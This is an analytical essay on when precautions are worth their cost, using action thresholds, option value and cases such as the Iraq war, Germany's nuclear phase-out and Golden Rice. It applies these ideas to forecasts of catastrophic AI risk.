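When an argument lowers the estimate of a risk, people still have to decide whether to guard against what remains. That depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much a precaution would cost and achieve. Decision theorists express this as an action threshold, the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost.

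### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability of a harm and *L* the loss it would cause. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the loss. Without the precaution, people should expect to lose *pL* on average. With it, they pay *C* for certain and still expect to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The precaution is worth taking when the second total is smaller:

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

Rearranging gives the threshold:

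p > C / (rL)

If a precaution costs 1 and would halve a loss of 100, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%.

A campaigner thinks the risk is 20%, and a sceptic persuades her that it is only 5%. The precaution now saves 2.5 on average instead of 10, but it still costs only 1, so she should keep it. If the sceptic persuades her that the risk is 1%, the precaution saves 0.5 and she should drop it. The sceptic can truthfully say in both cases that the campaigner greatly exaggerated the danger, but this changes what she should do only in the second case.

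Lowering a risk estimate from 20% to below 2% takes strong evidence. A risk of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and a risk of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, so the sceptic needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 12. The reassuring test results in the earlier chemical example had a ratio of 4. One piece of evidence with that ratio would lower the campaigner's estimate from 20% to about 6%, and she should keep the precaution. A second, independent piece with the same ratio would lower her estimate to about 1.5%, and she should then drop the precaution.

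She should also allow for the chance that the sceptic's argument is wrong. Suppose the risk falls to 0.5% if the argument is sound and stays at 20% if it is not. If she is 80% sure that it is sound, her overall estimate is 4.4% (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 20%), still above the threshold. She would have to be at least 92% sure of the argument before abandoning the precaution.

Under the formula, doubling a loss makes it exactly twice as bad, and costs and losses must be in the same units. The formula also leads to strange recommendations when a vast loss has a very small probability, a problem discussed in the next section.

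### Other ways to argue against a precaution

A sceptic who cannot show that the probability is below the threshold may be able to show that the threshold should be higher. In the same example, doubling the cost of the precaution raises the threshold from 2% to 4%. At the original cost, if the precaution removes only a tenth of the loss instead of half, the threshold rises to 10%, and a 5% risk no longer justifies the precaution.

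Reason objects that if rival countries kept building AI systems, a moratorium on data centres would make the United States lose its lead and might do little to prevent the harm. This argument concerns *C* and *r*, and someone could accept all of it while believing that AI is extremely dangerous.

A sceptic can also argue that the harm would be smaller than people think. Deaths from bombing in Britain, for example, were about a tenth of the pre-war estimate. If a precaution has a fixed cost and prevents a fixed share of deaths, then when the expected death toll is ten times smaller, the harm must be ten times more probable to justify the precaution.

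Many precautions come in stages, and each stage has its own risk threshold. Suppose the first stage of the precaution above costs 0.2 and removes 30% of the loss, while the second costs 0.8 and removes a further 20%. The thresholds are about 0.7% for the first stage and 4% for the second. At a risk of 3%, taking both stages is better than doing nothing, but taking only the first is better still. An argument that lowers the estimated risk from 20% to 3% should therefore lead to dropping the second stage and keeping the first.

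### The smoke-detector principle

Animals face a similar choice when they hear a noise in the bushes. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, supposes that fleeing uses 100 calories and that a lion's attack would do harm equivalent to a loss of 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. At 1%, 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms. The 100 flights together use 10,000 calories, which equals the loss from the one attack they prevent.

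Nesse compares this to a smoke detector, whose frequent false alarms people tolerate because a missed fire would be far worse. He uses the principle to explain why anxiety, vomiting and coughing so often seem excessive. His earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, gives a more extreme example, in which fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. The threshold for fleeing is then a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack, and 999 of every 1,000 flights at that threshold are unnecessary.

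Few defences give complete protection. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short contributions by scientists, Nesse proposed that a partial defence is worth using when it costs less than the amount by which it reduces expected harm. The same comparison produces the threshold C/(rL).

The 99% figure applies only to noises that barely reach the threshold for fleeing. The animal also flees from noises that almost certainly come from a lion, so false alarms make up less than 99% of all its flights. How much less depends on how often it hears such noises.

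The principle still changes how people should interpret a record of false alarms. Suppose precautions are justified whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. A government that took precautions against many separate 2% risks would be right to act each time, even though the feared harm would not occur in about 98% of cases. Mazur's finding that 42% of prominent health warnings were mistaken therefore does not show that people worried too much. To show that, a critic would have to compare the losses from needless precautions with the losses that useful ones prevented.

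The principle also doesn't justify every alarm, because it assumes that the response is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Friedman's preference for crying wolf over being eaten is reasonable only if the precautions he wants meet that condition. *Fear and Overreaction*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2009), restates Nesse's calculation and says that each species "has evolved to get the trade-off right", but adds that this makes sense only until conditions change. Natural selection adjusted the impala's threshold over many encounters with lions. Nobody has had comparable practice with a new technology, so people have to estimate the probabilities and the harm from each kind of error themselves.

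### When waiting brings information

An animal has to decide at once, but a government can often wait and learn more. Whether it should wait depends on which decisions it can reverse.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness. If people preserve it now, they can still develop it later, but they can't restore it after development. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they should demand a larger benefit from developing it now than they would if they had to decide once and for all, because development would give up the chance to use what they learn. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open.

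By the same reasoning, a precaution that can be stopped is worth starting at a lower probability of harm. Suppose the earlier precaution, which costs 1 and halves a loss of 100, works only if it starts now, and research will reveal within a year whether the harm is real. The first year costs 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 is due afterwards. A government that had to commit to the whole cost should start only if the probability of harm is above 2%. If it can stop after a year, it pays the 0.8 only when the research confirms the danger, so it should start at any probability above about 0.4%.

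Suppose instead that the government must pay the whole cost at the start and cannot recover it, but can start a year late. At a risk of 5%, well above the threshold, acting now gives an average total of 3.5 (the cost of 1 plus 5% of the remaining loss of 50). If a late start would still remove 45% of the loss, waiting and acting only if the research confirms the danger gives an average of 2.8. Waiting is therefore better unless a late start would remove less than 31% of the loss.

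These calculations assume that the research gives a definite answer within a year, which rarely happens. When evidence arrives slowly, as it did with asbestos, waiting gains little. But in the swine flu scare of 1976, useful information came within a few months, so storing the vaccine and waiting to use it would have had option value.

Both sides in a dispute about technology can appeal to irreversibility. People who fear AI point out that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Their opponents can reply that a pause is only partly reversible, since resuming research doesn't help a patient who died waiting for a treatment. Arrow and Fisher's argument counts against whichever action closes off more choices, so applying it requires establishing which action that is.

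Expecting to learn more about a risk does not automatically favour acting early, even when the harm is irreversible. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich modelled people whose consumption builds up a stock of something that may turn out to be harmful, as burning fuel builds up carbon dioxide. Better science would let these people respond more effectively later, which weakens the case for restraint now. But it may also bring very bad news, which gives them a reason to keep something in reserve. In the standard version of the model, the prospect of learning justifies more restraint now only if people's prudence, meaning how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk.

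### Probability and stakes

High stakes lower the probability at which people should act, but they do not make the harm more probable. In a September 2026 opinion article about AI, the international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg compares a 10% chance of rain with a 10% chance that humanity could be wiped out. Many people would leave their umbrella at home despite that chance of rain, but he thinks the same chance of extinction should at least make them stop and assess the risks. If carrying an umbrella is a fifth as unpleasant as getting soaked, it is worth taking one when the chance of rain is above 20%. A precaution against extinction could be worth taking at a far lower probability.

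People confuse preparing for a disaster with expecting it, though a family that insures its house does not expect a fire. Someone may see a government preparing for a disaster and conclude that the disaster is likely. Titmuss found a similar confusion among British planners in the 1930s. A sceptic may make the opposite mistake, showing that a harm is improbable and concluding that nobody should prepare for it.

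Keeping the probability of a harm separate from its stakes also makes disagreements easier to settle. If a campaigner says the probability is 20% and a sceptic says 5%, they can look for evidence about it. But if the campaigner privately believes 5% and says 20% because the stakes are high, that evidence won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the probability.

### Do stakes affect how much proof a claim needs?

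Some philosophers think that this separation cannot be complete, because scientists also have to decide when the evidence for a claim is good enough. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this decision involves a value judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that it is probable enough, and how probable it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

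Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and should leave decisions to the people who use those probabilities. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. People might reasonably demand different standards of safety for children and for animals, so no single standard for accepting "this batch is safe" suits both purposes. If scientists report a probability, each user can compare it with the threshold that fits their purpose.

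Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right, so the same problem arises. A defender of Jeffrey can reply that having a degree of belief differs from accepting a statement about it. This seems right about belief, but a scientist who publishes a probability still has to decide when it is ready.

In 2000, Heather Douglas applied the argument to earlier stages of research. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who classifies doubtful slides as cancer risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and one who classifies them as harmless risks the reverse. Any probability calculated from these counts therefore depends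 on such judgements. Douglas later qualified her position, arguing that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough, but that a scientist may not treat wanting a conclusion to be true as evidence for it.

Jeffrey's ideal is still worth aiming at when officials will compare the result with a threshold for action, although Douglas is convincing about doubtful slides. If researchers make a cautious estimate and officials then apply a low threshold because the stakes are high, the stakes are counted twice. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 1%, but researchers make cautious assumptions at each step and report 3%. Officials with a threshold of 2% will then take a precaution that is not worth taking. Cox made a similar complaint about the study by Hansen and colleagues. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by reporting how their estimate changes if they classify the doubtful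 cases the other way.

The same dispute affects counts of past warnings. Someone who thinks needless regulation is as bad as missed danger could reasonably ask for less than the 67% confidence that Hansen and Tickner required, and would then count more false alarms from the same evidence.

### Current estimates for AI

In the summer and autumn of 2022, a forecasting tournament asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, about threats to humanity. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%. For catastrophes caused by AI, the medians were 12% and about 2%. These figures predate ChatGPT's release, so they are now mainly a historical record.

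The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert forecast was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers. It was 10% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

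AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave similar or higher figures. The research group AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes them. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

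Some of those companies' current and former employees give higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this is his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He gave this figure in a series of interviews whose organisers admit that their sample was not representative.

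| Source of the estimate | Date | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel, median expert, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting panel, median expert, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | Same | 10% |
| AI researchers, median | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 10% |
| AI researchers, mean | December 2024 | Same | 18.3% |
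| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving | 2026 | Extinction | About 50% |

These figures describe different outcomes over different periods, so their order in the table does not rank people by pessimism. Hubinger's 10% is a much more alarming forecast than the panel's 10%, because it is for everyone dying within ten years. None of the figures is a measured frequency.

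Much lower estimates are also possible. Zachary Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried different ways of choosing and combining past cases to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The results ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. With a range that wide, the choice of reference class can determine whether a precaution is worthwhile.

### Where low and high forecasters agree

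People who disagree about the probability may still choose the same precautions. Suppose two people accept the forecasting panel's medians, but one expects slow progress and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, while the other expects rapid progress and puts it at 10%. If they agree on *C*, *r* and *L*, both will take a precaution when *C*/(*rL*) is below 2%, and neither will when it is above 10%. The table applies this to precautions of different effectiveness, with costs as a percentage of the loss *L*.

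| Share of the loss removed (*r*) | Both take it if the cost is | Only the high forecaster takes it at | Neither takes it if the cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 0.2% | 0.2% to 1% | Above 1% |
| 25% | Below 0.5% | 0.5% to 2.5% | Above 2.5% |
| 50% | Below 1% | 1% to 5% | Above 5% |
| 90% | Below 1.8% | 1.8% to 9% | Above 9% |

The percentages are small, but they apply to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people. If a precaution cut the expected loss by 10%, even the low forecaster should accept drawbacks as bad as 1.6 million deaths, and the high forecaster should accept drawbacks as bad as 8 million. Few proposals for isolating AI agents more securely during tests would have drawbacks nearly that bad. Even if better isolation cut the expected loss by only a thousandth, the low forecaster's limit would be equivalent to 16,000 deaths, so the two should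 probably still agree on it.

They are more likely to disagree about a long halt to AI development, which might remove much more of the risk but would also mean giving up far more, including whatever medicines and other benefits AI would have produced in the meantime. People's estimates of those benefits vary at least as much as their estimates of the danger.

The probability must also cover the same period as the precaution. For a catastrophe by 2030, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A measure that would halve the loss, but works only until 2030, is worth taking in both cases only if it costs less than 0.04% of the loss. Someone who used the figures for 2100 instead would greatly overvalue it.

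The disagreement nearly disappears for smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. If such an event did $100 billion of damage, a precaution that removed a tenth of the loss would be worth up to $6.2 billion by the experts' estimate and $3.5 billion by the public's. Any such precaution that cost less than $3.5 billion would be worth taking by all three groups' estimates.

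Optimism about AI is also compatible with precaution. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from highly capable AI more likely than bad ones. Of those optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the example at the start of this section, a 5% chance of a loss was enough to justify a precaution that halved the loss and required giving up a hundredth as much.

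People who agree about the probability may also disagree about policy. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio. Some of those who wanted a faster pace may have given low probabilities. Others may doubt that slowing down would reduce the danger, or think that its drawbacks would be too great.

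Forecasters could take a long time to agree on the probability. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which sceptics and people worried about AI discussed their disagreement and looked for the questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds most. Their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither side moved much. They expected one of the best questions they found to close the gap by only about one point. If that is typical, governments will still face both estimates in 2030, so postponing a decision until then has less option value than it would if decisive evidence were coming.

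## When does overreaction cost too much for caution to win by default?

We can't assume that overreaction is the less harmful error when a false alarm could do serious damage. An animal that runs from a harmless noise in the bushes loses only 100 calories, but a government that acts on a small chance of catastrophe may start a war, close safe power stations or keep a useful crop from people who need it.

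### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the American vice president, Dick Cheney, learned that a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden a month before the September attacks. Cheney said that even if the chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon was only one percent, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. *Worst-Case Scenarios*, a review by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron in the London Review of Books, quotes the remark from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. According to Carnegie Endowment (2006), Suskind thought Cheney would reason the same way about Saddam Hussein, who might one day build a bomb and hand it to terrorists.

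ABC News' *Who's Counting*, a column on mathematics in the news, points out that a chance of 1% or less can still justify action. Cheney's mistake was to treat the chance as a certainty, which makes the benefit of acting look a hundred times larger than it is. Suppose a terrorist bomb would kill 500,000 people and a war would certainly prevent it. If the probability of the bomb is 1%, the war would save 5,000 lives on average. Someone who treats the bomb as certain would accept a war that killed almost 500,000.

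Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that violence had directly killed roughly 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion. It put American spending on the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion, with future care for veterans adding about another trillion. The invasion did not cause all of those deaths, since the total includes the later war against Islamic State, and Saddam would have killed people had he stayed in power. Even if it caused only a tenth, the chance of the 500,000-death attack would have had to be about 6% to justify the war on these terms.

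That 6% refers to the chance of an attack, not the chance that Iraq had forbidden weapons. Waldron suggests that officials who sincerely suspected Iraq might have put the chance that it had them at one in three or one in five. For the attack to happen, Saddam would also have had to give a weapon to terrorists, and they would have had to use it successfully. If the chances of those two steps were one in twenty and one in five (invented figures), a one-in-three chance that he had weapons would mean a one-in-300 chance of an attack.

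The war also looks like an overreaction on the evidence available at the time. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and about two weeks before the invasion the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Supporters of the war could reply that Saddam admitted the inspectors only because an army was gathering on his border, and that the army could not stay there for ever. Keeping it there for a few more months would still have done little harm compared with invading.

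Waldron doubts that fear of weapons was everyone's real motive. He thinks some officials wanted to show what happens to a government that defies the United States. In public, leaders used the Munich analogy to help present inaction as the only possible error. According to The New Republic, President Bush quoted Churchill while warning against appeasing Saddam, and British Prime Minister Tony Blair told a doubting colleague, "You are Chamberlain, and I am Churchill."

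A precaution can bring about the harm it was supposed to prevent if an adversary reacts to it. The New Republic describes how the Munich analogy made the Korean War worse in this way. When Truman warned General Douglas MacArthur that advancing to the Chinese border might bring China into the war, MacArthur replied that stopping would be appeasement. He advanced, and China attacked. But the magazine goes too far in claiming that every appeal to Munich in more than 70 years has led to disaster, since Truman made one in 1950 and South Korea survived. The Daily Economy's *It Is Not 1938* (2024), an opinion article against American intervention abroad, argues more generally that people who act as though it were 1938 may make a great war more likely.

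Cheney's rule also gives no way to rank one danger above another. Waldron recounts that American officials suspected al-Qaeda of hiding target coordinates in digital photographs. Soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York several times in 2003, and he says the theory turned out to have almost no basis. A government facing fifty such 1% dangers would not have enough soldiers to treat them all as certain.

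### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. An earlier plan had also called for giving up nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives months before the accident.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, the economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how the first closures changed electricity production. Coal-fired plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because the extra air pollution raised the risk of death among people who breathed it.

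The estimate depends on how many deaths the pollution causes and what value economists put on each. Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper gave a higher figure, about $12 billion a year. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* explains that the working paper attributed 1,100 deaths a year in Germany to the extra pollution and valued each at $7.9 million, which comes to $8.7 billion. The published range replaced the $12 billion figure, but deaths from pollution remained the largest part of the estimate.

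Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident considerably to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. If an accident would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government has estimated for Fukushima, and the closures cost €3 billion a year, the bottom of the range, then closing the reactors pays only if it lowers the annual chance of such an accident by at least 1.5 percentage points. For that to be possible, the reactors would have to cause an accident about every 67 years on average.

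By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 15,000 years in total, with two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 750 years. Two accidents are a small sample, and one near a large German city could cost far more than Fukushima did. But at the historical rate, an accident would have to cost more than €2 trillion for the closures to break even.

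Opponents of nuclear power can fairly object that Germany could have avoided replacing it with coal by closing coal plants first or building wind and solar power faster. The estimate therefore measures the cost of closing reactors while coal plants were available to replace them, as Germany did. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later preprint not yet peer reviewed, also finds that the closures increased avoidable carbon emissions.

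Nobody can name the people who died because of the extra coal smoke, whereas a nuclear accident would have had identifiable victims and front-page coverage. Delay and anonymity can hide the victims of overreaction, just as they hid people dying from asbestos while officials did too little.

### Golden Rice

The harm from delaying a new technology is harder to measure, because somebody has to estimate what people would have gained from it. Golden Rice is a well-known example. In 2000, researchers in Europe announced that they had genetically modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Campaigners such as Greenpeace opposed the rice, and no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024.

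The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had already lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. Advocates of genetically modified crops have often used this figure against the campaigners who opposed the rice. The estimate depends on the assumptions that Golden Rice was available from about 2000 and that opposition kept it from farmers.

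The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover challenged that history in 2016, arguing that the rice was still not ready because breeders had not matched the yields of the varieties farmers already grew. The rice of 2000 also contained little beta-carotene, and a version with up to 23 times as much appeared only in 2005. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blames much of the slow development on regulation, which he says made ordinary steps of plant breeding expensive and difficult.

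Both sides are probably partly right, so the estimate should be lower. If excessive caution explains three of the ten years, the same method gives about 420,000 lost years of life instead of 1.4 million. The figure falls further if many families would not have eaten yellow rice, or if vitamin capsules would have reached the same children anyway. The loss could still be large, but the evidence that precaution killed people is much weaker here than in Germany, where researchers had hourly records of what the power plants did.

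### Whether people stop listening

False alarms may also do harm later, by teaching people to ignore warnings. In Aesop's fable, the boy's neighbours stop coming when he cries wolf, and the wolf eats his sheep. If real people behave like the neighbours, Friedman's readiness to cry wolf over AI has a drawback that he leaves out.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place, which makes tornadoes a good subject for research on the effects of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by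 14% to 32%.

Those effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter inferred them from casualties and did not observe who took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents soon after severe weather. They found that residents' odds of protecting themselves were about 18% lower where a county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher.

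However, nearly 65% of respondents thought false alarms were very rare where they lived, rating their frequency one or two out of ten, when in most areas over half of all warnings were false. The actual share of false alarms did not predict what people believed. It is hard to see how false alarms that people had not noticed could have made them complacent, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution in interpreting it.

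*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether residents took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to protect themselves. But the surveys could easily have missed a real effect. The average share of false alarms was about 87%, and for about 30% of respondents it was 100%, so few respondents lived in places with reliable warnings for comparison.

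An experiment can rule out differences between counties. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but a freeze on untreated roads brought a large penalty. A computer advised them, and the experimenters varied how often it recommended salt unnecessarily. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, one version recommended salting 45 times and was wrong 29 times (64%), and a more cautious one recommended it 56 times and was wrong 38 times (68%). Participants trusted the more cautious version less and followed it less often.

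The press release emphasises this finding and calls the effect moderate. But LeClerc and Joslyn also found that slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference, and that both very low and very high rates led to worse decisions. Lim and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect. These results are consistent if people tolerate a fairly high rate of false alarms but lose trust when it rises further.

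Telling participants the probability of a freeze improved both their compliance and their decisions, and it helped more than adjusting the rate. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly advises agencies to be open with the public, because openness can limit scepticism. Someone told there is a 30% chance of ice has no reason to feel deceived when the roads stay dry. Many of the residents Trainor and colleagues interviewed made a distinction of this kind without prompting. Some described a false alarm as a warning that forecasters should not have given, and others as a reasonable warning of something that did not happen.

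Missing a real danger also damages trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts two kinds of error about volcanoes. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated tens of thousands of people from around La Soufrière. The major eruption they feared never came, but the evacuation was later considered justified. The failure to evacuate people from around Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, where an eruption killed about 23,000 in 1985, is still criticized.

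Both effects on trust belong in the calculation of when to act. Let *F* be the future harm from losing trust after a false alarm, and *M* the future harm from losing trust after a missed danger. The action threshold, previously C/(rL), becomes:

p > (C + F) / (rL + F + M)

In the earlier example, where a precaution costs 1 and halves a loss of 100, the threshold probability was 2%. If a false alarm does further harm of 1, the threshold rises to about 3.9%. If a missed danger also does further harm of 10, it falls to about 3.3%. Lost trust therefore matters most when the precaution itself demands little, as when a family spends ten minutes in a cellar.

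Nobody has comparable evidence about warnings of new technologies. Tornado warnings come from one agency many times a year, while warnings about AI come from many people who disagree, and the worst of the disasters they predict could happen only once. The tornado studies give some reason to avoid repeated, confident predictions of imminent disaster, but less reason to keep quiet about a 5% risk, as long as the person giving the warning states that figure.

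### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harms before they have proof, cannot guide anyone. Suppose a rule forbids any step that might do grave harm until somebody has shown that it is safe. The rule forbids selling a new drug, because the drug might turn out to be another thalidomide. But it also forbids keeping the drug off the market, because patients may go on dying of the disease without it. In Sunstein's view, the rule seems to offer guidance only because people look at just one of the two dangers.

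Cheney's doctrine, which treats a 1% chance of danger as a certainty, would also have forbidden the invasion of Iraq. There was surely at least a 1% chance that the war would help terrorists find recruits and weapons, or persuade another hostile government that it needed a bomb. According to Waldron in the London Review of Books, Sunstein himself objects that the doctrine takes too little account of the costs of responding. Sunstein calls the new dangers that a precaution creates, such as coal smoke in Germany, "substitute risks".

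Sunstein prefers to weigh costs against benefits, but Waldron objects to how he measures them. Economists often value safety by what people would pay for it. A person who doesn't have $100,000 cannot pay that much to avoid a 10% chance of dying of cancer, so this method values her life at less than $1 million. It therefore undercounts harm to the poor. This can bias an argument for or against caution, since poor people may suffer most from an untested product or from being denied a useful one.

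Other philosophers have tried to save the principle by narrowing it. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only under conditions that he takes from John Rawls. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when:

- they have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that this option guarantees
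- the other options could end in outcomes they cannot accept

He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which rules out invented disasters. This version seldom applies, so it does not forbid everything. It would not have supported the invasion of Iraq, since the war itself could have had unacceptable results. It supports a halt to AI only if people would give up most of AI's potential benefits with little regret, and many would not.

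Daniel Steel proposes a different test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). Anyone using the principle must first say how strong the evidence and how bad the harm must be to justify a precaution. A precaution fails the test if the same standard would rule it out too. Among the precautions that pass, people should prefer the cheaper ones. By this test, someone who would close a reactor because it could plausibly cause many deaths may not replace it with coal, which almost certainly causes many deaths. Wind power might pass.

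Steel's test answers Sunstein's charge of contradiction, and people can use it without exact probabilities. It helps less when several precautions pass and the safer ones cost more. Somebody then has to judge whether the extra safety is worth the extra cost, which is the comparison Sunstein wanted.

### Very small chances of enormous losses

If the possible loss is large enough, weighing harms against benefits will favor acting at almost any probability. For example, a precaution that would halve the risk of human extinction but do as much harm as a million deaths is worth taking if the risk is above 1 in 4,000, counting only the eight billion people now alive. If 10 million billion possible future people are also counted, that threshold falls to 1 in 5 billion. Anyone who could describe a conceivable route to extinction could then demand almost any sacrifice.

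The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating chances below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He had worked out that a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within a day, and such men do not worry about dying that day. Some modern philosophers also favour ignoring very small probabilities. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and people can get round it by dividing up a risk. Ten separate 1-in-20,000 dangers would each be ignored, though together they are just as likely to kill someone as a single 1-in-2,000 danger, which would count.

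Many disputed risks do not raise the problem of tiny probabilities. The forecasts for AI in the previous section were mostly between 2% and 10%, and people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. Someone who rejects those forecasts should argue that they are wrong, because calling the argument a trick with tiny probabilities just assumes that they are.

This reply covers the size of the risk but not the effect of a given precaution. A measure that lowers a 5% risk by one part in a billion has only a 1-in-20-billion chance of making the difference, and multiplying that chance by the value of the whole human future brings back the original problem. It is reasonable to ask for some evidence of how a large and expensive measure would reduce the danger, as well as evidence that the danger exists.

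### What slowing AI might cost

The economist Charles Jones compares the benefits of AI with the danger in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People decide how long to use it before they stop for good, keeping what they have gained. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in it. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as:

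g > δv

Jones starts with *v* at about 6. Another year of AI then adds 10% to consumption against an expected loss equivalent to 6%, so people should continue. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of everyone dying. If the benefit falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after about four and a half years, when the total risk of everyone dying would be about 4%.

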